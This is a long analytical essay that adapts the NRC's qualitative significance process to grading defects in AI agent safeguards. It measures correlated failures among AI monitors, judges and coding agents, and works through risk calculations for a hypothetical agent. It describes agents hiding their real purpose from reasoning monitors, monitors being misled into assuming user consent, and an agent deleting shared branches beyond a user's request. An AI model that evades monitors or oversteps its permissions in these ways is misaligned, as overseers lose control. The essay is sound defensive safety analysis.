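Nuclear regulators don't require a calculation when the inputs are poor. For digital safety systems, the NRC told applicants to assume that a shared software fault would occur and analyse the consequences, rather than estimate its likelihood. The agency has a separate procedure for defects its usual methods don't suit, first issued in 2006 after reviews criticised how it dealt with uncertainty and delay. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) explains the reasoning.

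Staff can use this route if another part of the rules directs them to it, or if they find that no other method fits and a review panel agrees. In one of the NRC's examples, the frequency of an initiating event is very uncertain and the remaining safeguards will probably fail, so a small change in the assumed frequency can change the colour. An AI developer is in a very similar position. The agency has used the route for portable emergency equipment, because too little was known about how reliable the equipment and its operators would be. It has also used the route for wrongly packed radioactive shipments, a mistake its existing rules did not cover.

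The staff first try to rule out colours, and may use deliberately extreme assumptions to do so. For instance, if a defect would be no worse than yellow even at the highest plausible frequency, they can exclude red. The NRC warns against then using such a figure as the starting point for the rest of the discussion, because the staff chose it to be extreme.

They then consider six attributes:

- defence in depth, meaning how many independent layers of protection remain
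- safety margin
- whether the same problem affects other equipment
- how badly the defect has weakened the equipment
- exposure time
- whether people could recover the lost function in time.

Staff may add other circumstances that clearly bear on safety, and must give a basis for each attribute they rely on. Finally, they weigh everything together and choose a colour.

Most of these questions make sense for an AI defect. For the incomplete permission rule, a reviewer could find out whether other tools are missing from the list, how long the gap has existed and whether deleted files can be restored, without knowing how often the agent attempts a wrongful deletion. The answers would probably separate a serious defect from a trivial one.

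The last step is the weak one, because the procedure doesn't say how to weight the attributes, so two panels could reach different colours from the same facts. NRC staff began work on a more formal, numerical way to combine the attributes, but dropped it after comments from inside and outside the agency and a fall in the number of cases. They could manage without it because the route is for exceptional findings. The NRC accepts that if one type of finding becomes more frequent, its staff may need to develop a new tool for it. AI developers are likely to find from the start that most of their defects have poorly known inputs.

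## How often do AI safeguards fail together?

Different AI models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would explain. Researchers have measured this for exam questions and computer programs, but have published much less about safety monitors. To grade a defect, an analyst needs the probability that all the remaining safeguards miss the same attempt, and can't get it by testing each safeguard separately.

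### What learned safeguards have in common

Two copies of one monitor will nearly always fail together, but monitors from different companies can share weaknesses too. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that AI models write, defend and test. He lists six things that two such models may have in common:

- training data
- a base model, or a "teacher" model whose output both learned from
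- training methods and supplier
- surrounding software, instructions and information sources
- the way they check, whether by learned judgement, fixed rules or proof
- the standard they check against, such as one written specification.

Buying a monitor from a second supplier may avoid a shared base model, but it probably doesn't avoid shared training data, because suppliers use much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and the models made broadly the same errors.

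Monitors can also fail together because they depend on the same information. If several monitors read an agent's reasoning, an agent that leaves its real purpose out of that reasoning may evade them all, even if the monitors use different models. Astra-class models evaded such monitors in some of OpenAI's tests. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions would not have this weakness.

Monitors that have nothing else in common can still fail together if one reads the other's conclusion. For example, if one monitor wrongly notes that the user approved a deletion, and the next reads that note before deciding, the second monitor has false evidence for allowing the deletion. People are vulnerable to this too. In an experiment that Ghanem describes, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure.

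### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among each question's three wrong options. On Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

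Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the Stanford questions accuracy mattered more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them.

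The same researchers had 20 models match résumés to job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not necessarily all error, but it shows that a twentieth model can add little to the other nineteen.

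Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, compares the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

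Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.013. The expected agreement is therefore 0.653. If they actually agree on 0.80 of the questions, CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or 0.42. Independent models score 0, and the maximum is 1. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.)

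Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Similarity also biased models that judged other models. Nine models marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B right 67 per cent of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent in the multiple-choice version. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and a monitor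 might approve an agent's bad decision for the same reason.

### From exam questions to monitors

These studies give good reason to expect monitors' failures to overlap, but their figures can't be used directly to set a grade. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Grading requires the probability that one safeguard is wrong when the other is. Two models could each fail on 10 per cent of questions and always choose the same wrong option when both fail, yet fail together on only 1 per cent of questions, the rate expected if their failures were independent. A monitor that can only raise an alarm or stay silent has just one way to miss an attack, so any two monitors that miss the same attack count as agreeing.

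CAPA is more informative for such monitors because, when there are only two possible outputs, it depends on how often the monitors' errors coincide. But it counts missed attacks and false alarms together. Exam questions also stay the same whatever the model answers, whereas an attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it gets past a monitor.

How safeguards are combined also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, which is little help in an exam because nobody knows which model to believe. But if any one of 15 monitors can block an action, an attack succeeds only when all of them miss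 it, which corresponds to the 1.6 per cent of questions that every model got wrong.

Even 1.6 per cent is far higher than it would be if the models failed independently, since 15 such models, each as good as the best one, would almost never all fail together. Letting any monitor block an action also increases false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they flag 14 per cent.

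### Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI models in place of students. They gave the original missile-interceptor specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random cases, as Knight and Leveson had done with their students' programs.

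Twenty-seven programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This 3.7-fold excess is much smaller than the students' tenfold excess only because of one very poor program. That program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, so many of its failures would coincide with theirs by chance. Without it, the expected number drops to about 31, while at least 419 joint failures remain, an excess of about thirteenfold.

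Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same cases, which is possible only if 16 of the programs had identical failures. These 16 came from several agents and all three languages. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

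If one of those 16 programs fails and its backup is chosen at random from the other 47, the backup also fails at least 15 times in 47, or about a third of the time. The average program failed on about 4 cases in 10,000, so an analyst who assumed that programs fail independently would underestimate the backup's chance of failing when needed by a factor of about 800.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that voting is useful. Much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program, because the other 47 failed only 173 times on average. A longer acceptance test might have helped more than voting. A program that fails on 400 cases in a million has a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in 10,000 random tests, so a test of that length would probably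 have removed most of the shared faults.

Programs also failed together in a broader study, which matters because a single specification with awkward geometry may not be typical. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and checked which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed. On ordinary inputs, about 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allows, the figure was 72 per cent.

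A vote among five programs improved reliability by only 44 per cent as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure was 24 per cent. The choice of models made a large difference, the programming language a small one, and the instructions to the model almost none. The best combination, OpenAI's GPT-OSS with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69 per cent, but no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone.

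The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. Similarly, two monitors might miss different attacks in a small test because of the same underlying fault, and then fail together on attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less similar to other models' failures, which seems to contradict Kim's and Goel's results. This may be partly because they compared strong models with weak ones as well as with each other, and a strong model avoids many of the simple errors that weak models share. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, so it is still unclear whether two of today's best monitors would miss the same attacks.

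### Tests of layered safeguards

Some researchers have begun to test safeguards together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether fixed rules and language-model judges fail independently when they check an agent's actions. According to the paper, the closest earlier measurement tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training. The defences included text filters, a safety classifier, an added instruction to encourage refusal, and two probes, which look for signs of danger in a model's internal activity.

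Failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that could be compared. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical failures. Most of them disappeared among cases of similar difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result for two probes that read the same network at different depths and learned from the same examples. Because they share so much, these probes should be among the defences most likely to have a special link between their failures. Those failures had a correlation of 0.646, but this was only 0.026 above the level the study would expect without such a link.

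An analyst should grade the defect using the joint miss rate, without correcting it for how hard the attacks are to detect. An attack that gets past both probes does the same harm whether the probes share a flaw or the attack is hard for any detector to catch. The cause matters when choosing a repair, because replacing one probe with a different kind may achieve little if the attacks themselves are hard to detect.

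The test must also use the same input for every safeguard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes attacking each safeguard separately, with a prompt designed to defeat it, from sending one prompt through all of them. Two safeguards may each fail to stop a request for the same dangerous recipe, but only when the request is worded differently for each. A deployed system usually passes one prompt to every safeguard, so its failure on demand depends on whether one wording defeats them all.

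Rules and learned judges might complement each other, but their separate miss rates aren't enough to establish that. *Evaluate the Stack* cites an earlier test in which a rule layer missed 52.9 per cent of cases and three judges had accuracies between 83.6 and 85.2 per cent. Suppose one judge misses 15 per cent of attacks. The share that both the rules and the judge miss could be anywhere from zero to 15 per cent, and would be about 8 per cent if their misses were independent. Even the worst case is less than double the independent figure, because the rules miss so much on their own. For two safeguards that each look very reliable, the joint miss rate could exceed the independent figure by a much larger factor.

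### How to use joint misses in a grade

Suppose a developer runs monitors A and B on the same 1,000 attacks. Each misses 50, and both miss the same 20.

| | B catches the attack | B misses the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches the attack | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| A misses the attack | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Monitor B misses 5 per cent of all attacks but 20/50, or 40 per cent, of those that A has missed. The two together miss

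0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent, eight times the 0.25 per cent that independence would give. The correlation between their failures is only 0.37, near the lower end of the range for the seven jailbreak defences. If each monitor missed only 1 attack in 100, the same correlation would make joint misses nearly 40 times as common as under independence. A moderate correlation can therefore mean a large error in the estimate, especially when failures are rare.

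The analyst should choose the figure according to where the defect is. If the defect is in the permission rule and both monitors still work, the remaining probability of failure on demand is 0.02. If the defect has disabled monitor A, that probability is 0.05, because monitor B has to check every attempt, not just those that A would have missed. The baseline is still 0.02, so the defect adds 0.03 to the probability of harm for each attempt that reaches the monitors. In both cases, the 40 per cent is a step in calculating the pair's joint miss rate, not the miss rate for monitor B alone.

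For screening, 0.02 falls between mitigation credits of 1 and 2, and a cautious analyst would use 1. Multiplying 5 per cent by 5 per cent would give 1 in 400 and a credit of 2, and that one-unit difference changes the significance grade by one colour.

The 40 per cent comes from only 50 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. Adding attacks that A catches doesn't make the estimate more precise, since only A's misses count. If A missed 1 attack in 1,000, the developer would need about 50,000 attacks to collect 50 misses. It would help to save every attack that A misses and run B on those alone, and to repeat the test whenever either monitor changes.

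### When the agent and its monitor share a weakness

An agent and its monitor can have the same blind spot. Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio, which for a monitor is

ratio = miss rate on the agent's own mistakes / miss rate on mistakes from other sources.

If the monitor misses 20 per cent of the agent's own mistakes but 5 per cent of mistakes from other sources, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 suggests independence, and a lower one means the monitor is better at catching this agent's mistakes than those from other sources. To measure the ratio, a developer assembles cases with known flaws, some from the agent and some from elsewhere, and adds flawless cases for comparison. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of flaw, with its margin of error, because a monitor may be independent of an agent on one kind but not another.

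The ratio may be high only because the agent's own mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones, in which case an unrelated monitor would also have a ratio of 4. Running a second, unrelated monitor on both sets would help separate the explanations. Either way, the analyst needs the 20 per cent miss rate on the agent's own mistakes for a grade, because those are the mistakes the monitor will face in use. The ordinary miss rate also limits how high the ratio can go. A monitor that misses 40 per cent of planted mistakes can't have a ratio above 2.5, however closely it resembles the agent.

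Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one source would fail together when used to build, defend and test software. He specifies results that would refute this hypothesis but did not run an experiment.

### Alignment techniques that may fail for the same reasons

Without joint measurements, researchers can still compare the conditions under which techniques might fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, did this for seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making a model act as people intend. They considered seven conditions:

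- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, in money or lost performance.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat a safeguard.
- **Narrow training:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many other areas.
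- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

In the table of their judgements, × means the technique may fail under the condition, – means it is not especially vulnerable, and ? means the answer is unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Evaluation | Generalisation |
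|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's output | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| AI feedback: a model rates the output by written rules | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate: models argue before a human judge | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering: developers alter a model's internal representations | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
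| Scientist AI: a system that explains but does not pursue goals | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification: people split up hard tasks for weaker AIs, then train a stronger one on the results | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three easiest methods to add to current training, but they share five weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is risky. They suggest investigating a combination of debate and representation engineering, because only poor generalisation clearly threatens both.

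However, a shared × is weaker evidence than a shared failure. Suppose a condition holds in 10 per cent of cases, and two techniques each fail 1 per cent of the time without it. If each fails half the time when the condition holds, they fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent with the same overall rates. If each fails only 5 per cent of the time when it holds, they fail together 1.7 times as often as under independence, yet both pairs could have the same marks in the table.

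The comparison with layers of protection is also loose. A reserve parachute acts after the main one has failed, but most of these techniques shape the model itself. Debate training, for example, isn't a backup that catches the errors of human-feedback training. Dung and Mai also acknowledge that some techniques may not be compatible. Cost is a separate problem from unreliability, because a technique that nobody pays for isn't used at all.

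Some of the marks are also doubtful. The table shows iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. That would raise its weaknesses from two to four, and it would no longer be among the techniques with the fewest. They also write at one point that representation engineering is vulnerable to deception but not generalisation, although their table and detailed analysis list both as weaknesses. They describe the work as exploratory, and it is more useful as a list of conditions to include in joint tests than as a source of probabilities.

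### Making safeguards fail on different cases

Choosing models by how little their failures overlap seems better than choosing them by supplier. Nogueira and colleagues' most successful combination was the one whose failures were least alike. A developer could run several candidate monitors on the attacks its current monitor misses and add the one that catches the most.

Safeguards can also use different methods of checking. A rule that blocks every deletion without a person's approval isn't affected by a persuasive explanation that could mislead a language model. Ghanem recommends fixed rules, conventional testing tools and mathematical proofs wherever they apply. Their usual weakness is that they don't cover every case, as with the incomplete permission rule.

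Giving monitors different information can help too. One could read the agent's reasoning, another could read only its commands, and a third could compare the files before and after each task. The file comparison would come too late to prevent a deletion, but it could stop the agent from continuing and prompt someone to restore the files. Ghanem advises having any human reviewer record a judgement before seeing the monitors' decisions.

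Adding safeguards doesn't help if they all check against the same faulty instructions. Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to compare angles. Similarly, if a company never states whether an agent may delete old backups, several well-designed monitors could all approve the deletion. Someone with authority over the system has to decide what it should do.

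Adding a weaker safeguard can reduce risk more than adding a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose the existing monitor misses 5 per cent of attacks. Adding a similar monitor that misses only 4 per cent of all attacks, but 60 per cent of those the first one misses, would leave 3 per cent of attacks undetected. Adding a simple rule that misses half of all attacks, independently of the monitor, would leave 2.5 per cent undetected, even though the rule alone misses more than ten times as many attacks as the second monitor.

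## What grade would a defect in an AI agent receive?

The same defect can receive a low or high grade, depending on whether the analyst assumes the remaining safeguards fail independently. The example below grades two defects in one agent, using hypothetical numbers.

### One agent, three safeguards

Suppose a company's agent carries out a million tasks a year and attempts a destructive action that nobody requested in 1 task out of 10,000. That makes 100 attempts a year, counting each retry as a separate attempt. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, adapted from Anthropic's own incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). The agent searched the shared server for branches that seemed to match and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

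The invented company has three safeguards:

- a coded permission rule that blocks destructive commands and fails 1 time in 1,000
- a learned monitor that reads the user's requests and the agent's commands, and misses 1 attempt in 100
- a person who must approve any action that could destroy data, and who wrongly approves 1 attempt in 10.

If all three fail, the company suffers a loss. Losses differ in size, so the grade has to refer to one size. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible damage to a whole company scores 10. In this example, a loss means harm of about level 7.

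If the safeguards fail independently, the baseline risk is

100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.0001 losses a year.

The significance grade depends on the added losses, averaged over a year. The grade is very low for added losses up to 0.001, low up to 0.01, moderate up to 0.1 and high above that.

### Two defects that each last three months

Defect A is a gap in the permission rule, which omits a tool that the agent uses in a tenth of its tasks. Assume that a tenth of the destructive attempts also go through that tool. The rule never stops those attempts and still fails on 1 in 1,000 of the others, so its failure on demand is

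0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009.

The risk with the defect is 100 × 0.1009 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01009 losses a year. Subtracting the baseline and multiplying by the quarter of the year for which the defect lasted gives

(0.01009 − 0.0001) × 1/4 = 0.0025,

which is low.

Defect B is a configuration error that disconnects both the monitor and the approval step. Every attempt that gets past the rule now causes a loss, so the risk is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 losses a year. The increase is

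(0.1 − 0.0001) × 1/4 = 0.025,

which is moderate. B adds ten times as much risk as A, so the company should fix B first. Most engineers would probably have chosen the same order without a calculation, since B removes two safeguards out of three and A only leaves a gap in one.

The result for A assumes that the approval step doesn't use the rule's list of tools. If it did, the missing entry would also remove the approval, and A would add 0.025 losses, the same as B.

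### The ranking reverses

The agent often attempts a wrongful deletion because it has misread a request. The monitor reads the same request and may misread it the same way. Suppose the monitor therefore misses 30 per cent of the agent's attempts instead of 1 per cent. Suppose also that the people who approve actions know the monitor has already checked each action, so they take the lack of an alert as a sign that the action is safe and wrongly approve half of the attempts the monitor missed.

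The table adds these two changes one at a time. The first three columns of figures give the annual rate of loss while the system is in that state. The last two give the added losses averaged over the year.

| What the analyst assumes | Baseline | With A | With B | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.1 | 0.0025, low | 0.025, moderate |
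| The monitor misses 30% | 0.003 | 0.303 | 0.1 | 0.075, moderate | 0.024, moderate |
| The monitor misses 30% and approvers miss 50% | 0.015 | 1.51 | 0.1 | 0.37, high | 0.021, moderate |

For A in the last row, the calculation is (1.5135 − 0.015) × 1/4 = 0.37. In the second row, A adds three times as much risk as B, though both are graded moderate. In the last row, A adds about 18 times as much as B and has the higher grade, so the company should fix A first.

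A's risk depends heavily on the monitor and the approvers because nothing else can stop a deletion through the omitted tool. B disconnects them, so the risk with B is 0.1 in every row. Their quality affects B's grade only through the baseline, because disconnecting them adds slightly less risk when they work less well. A small risk increase can therefore indicate poor safeguards. The baseline should appear beside the grade, because here it rises 150-fold without any defect.

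### How well real monitors and approvers do

The dependent figures are closer to the published evidence than the independent ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a learned monitor, instead of a person, approves or blocks commands. Anthropic tested the monitor on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. The monitor missed only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

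In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the monitor so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. This removes one source of dependence between the agent's errors and the monitor's, but another remains because both still read the same ambiguous request.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* reports an independent test of the monitor on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the action was not. The monitor missed 70 per cent of the dangerous actions that reached it, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and a Claude model did the first labelling, so this rate is probably near the upper end of what a company would see. Some file edits never reached the monitor,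 which raised the overall miss rate to 81 per cent.

The next table puts each measured miss rate into the invented example and keeps the approvers at 10 per cent.

| Test of the monitor | Miss rate | Added by A |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.014, moderate |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the monitor | 7% | 0.017, moderate |
| Dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 11% | 0.027, moderate |
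| Real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.042, moderate |
| Ambiguous tasks | 70% | 0.18, high |

None of these rates would give A a low grade, and the last three put it ahead of B.

People did much worse than the invented approvers. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic had 1,053 professionals do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. They approved it 86 per cent of the time. They blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing human approval with its monitor. Even so, it seems optimistic to assume that an approval step would let through only 1 attempt in 10.

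In the study, the monitor missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4 per cent of all the commands. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100. The excess is small only because the testers missed most of the commands. They caught 15 per cent of the commands that the monitor had blocked but only 5 per cent of those it had missed. The testers were reviewing the commands in place of the monitor, so trust in it can't explain this difference. Some commands were probably harder for both to catch.

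At a joint miss rate of 10.4 per cent, A would add 0.26 losses and B 0.022. A would be graded high and B moderate, as in the last row of the earlier table.

### Which inputs move the grade most

Changing one input at a time shows where an error would matter. Each row starts from the independent case.

| Input changed | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025, low | 0.025, moderate |
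| Attempts per year: 100 to 1,000 | 0.025, moderate | 0.25, high |
| Duration of each defect: 3 to 12 months | 0.010, low | 0.10, moderate |
| Share of attempts through the omitted tool: 10% to 50% | 0.012, moderate | 0.025, moderate |
| Rule's failure on demand: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.0025, low | 0.25, high |
| Approvers' misses: 10% to 86% | 0.021, moderate | 0.025, moderate |
| Monitor's misses: 1% to 30% | 0.075, moderate | 0.024, moderate |

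Only the monitor's miss rate reverses the order by itself, because the estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of 30 if the company tested the monitor on the wrong cases. A's risk is a product, so a tenfold error in the number of attempts would matter as much as one in the miss rate. But the company can count attempts in its logs and usually find out when a tool was added.

The number of attempts affects both grades but never the order, because it multiplies both risks equally. If the defects last equally long, A adds more risk than B when, to a close approximation,

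joint misses of monitor and approvers > rule's failure on demand / share of attempts through the omitted tool.

The right-hand side is 0.001/0.1, or 1 in 100. The company should fix B first only if the monitor and the approvers together miss fewer than about 1 attempt in 100. It can check this without knowing how often the agent misbehaves.

### A second copy or a different kind of check

If the company wants another safeguard to limit the harm from the next gap in the rule, a second copy of the monitor would add almost nothing. A different learned monitor would be better, but perhaps not by much. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, one learned judge missed 59 of 560 actions that it should have blocked. A second, equally accurate judge missed 29 of those 59 (49 per cent). A set of coded rules missed only seven of them (12 per cent), although it was slightly less accurate than either judge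 on the full set.

The table applies these shares to defect A in the case where the monitor misses 30 per cent and the approvers miss half of that.

| Added check | Share of the monitor's misses that it also misses | Added by A |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.37, high |
| Identical copy of the monitor | 100% | 0.37, high |
| Different learned monitor | 49% | 0.18, high |
| Coded check on familiar actions | 12% | 0.045, moderate |
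| Coded check on unfamiliar actions | 53% | 0.20, high |

The last row assumes that the coded check misses 53 per cent of the actions the monitor has missed, roughly the rate at which the study's rules missed actions of a kind they weren't written for. The 12 per cent is probably too favourable for a new system, because the developers had tuned the rules on some of the test actions. In the study's main test, the rules' misses were not significantly correlated with the judges', but there were too few joint misses to establish independence. On another team's collection of risky commands, the overlap in misses was about midway between independence and complete overlap.

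The study found no clear advantage in using judges from different suppliers when it had reliable records of which models had answered. Adding rules for cloud services to the existing rule layer reduced that layer's own misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

If the coded check relied on the permission rule's list of tools, A would still add 0.37 losses. The check could instead compare the files a command would delete with the files the user named.

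A second check reduces misses only if it can block an action by itself. Anthropic's monitor has two stages, and the second can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it can't catch a dangerous action that the first missed. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but raised misses of real dangerous actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. That may be a reasonable trade for an agent that takes millions of actions.

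### Ranges instead of single values

Suppose the company can only say that each input lies within the limits below.

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 200 |
| Share of attempts through the omitted tool | 5% | 20% |
| Rule's failure on demand | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Joint misses of monitor and approvers | 0.1% | 15% |
| Duration of each defect | 2 months | 4 months |

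Defect A could then add from 0.0004 to 2.0 losses, which covers all four grades. Defect B could add from 0.0035 to 0.13, which covers low to high. The ends of these ranges are unlikely, because every input would have to be at its most or least favourable limit at once, but the ranges help show which inputs to measure first. A's highest figure is about 4,800 times its lowest. Joint misses account for a factor of 150, and the other inputs together account for a factor of 32.

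Suppose the company then tests the monitor and the approvers on the same attempts, and finds that between 10 and 15 per cent get past both. A's range shrinks to between 0.04 and 2.0, so it is moderate or high. B can still be anything from low to high. But A now adds more risk than B at every point within the limits, even if A lasted two months and B lasted four, so the company knows to fix A first.

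### When to refuse a low grade

Weak safeguards can look extremely strong together if we assume they fail independently. Dung and Mai give the example of ten alignment techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together 1 time in 10 billion. But if one shared condition defeats all ten in 1 case out of 100, they are no better than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

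Even when nobody has measured how much two safeguards' misses overlap, the analyst can put an upper limit on the overlap, because the two can't both miss more attempts than the better one misses alone. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of attempts and the approvers miss 10 per cent, the share that both miss is between 0 and 1 per cent, and is 0.1 per cent if their misses are independent. The analyst should calculate the grade assuming independence and again assuming complete overlap, and give a low or very low grade only if both results support it. Defect A is low at 0.0025 under independence but moderate at 0.025 under complete overlap, so its provisional grade should be moderate.

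This limit is only as reliable as the separate miss rates. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of planted attacks but 30 per cent of the agent's own mistakes, assuming complete overlap but using the 1 per cent figure still makes A look 15 times less serious than it is in the worst case above. The analyst should therefore not count a safeguard towards a low grade until somebody has tested it on the agent's own attempts, or on cases that closely resemble them.

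Some defects can still receive a low grade under this rule. If the omitted tool accounted for only 1 attempt in 100,000, A would add at most 0.00025 losses, even if the monitor and the approvers missed everything. That is very low, whatever the dependence between the monitor and the approvers. NRC inspectors could use the same reasoning when they treated a weakened train as a failed one.

The drawback of the rule is that a company with few tests will have many defects it can't grade as low. If all forty of its open defects are provisionally high, the grades no longer help it choose among them. It can then rank them by the lower estimate, as long as nobody uses that estimate to justify closing a defect. It should also test the safeguard that appears in the most calculations, since one set of results may settle many grades.

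### What the grader should record

NRC guidance requires enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to reconstruct how a finding got its colour. For an AI agent, the record should contain at least:

- what the defect does, with known facts separate from assumptions
- when it began and ended, and how the grader knows
- the number of attempts counted, the number of tasks they came from, and how staff looked for attempts that raised no alarm
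- each remaining safeguard's misses and tests as raw counts, and where the test cases came from
- how many cases the safeguards missed together, or a statement that nobody has measured this
- the baseline, and the grades under independence and complete overlap
- other defects that were open at the same time.

The end date should be the day the repair passes a test, as in NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025). For defect A, someone should confirm that the corrected rule blocks a deletion through the omitted tool.

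The record also needs to include the model version that answered in each test. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the supplier used an older model than the study had requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. For 36 of those 50, only a field in the log showed the substitution. A company whose supplier did the same could end up relying on a different monitor from the one it tested.

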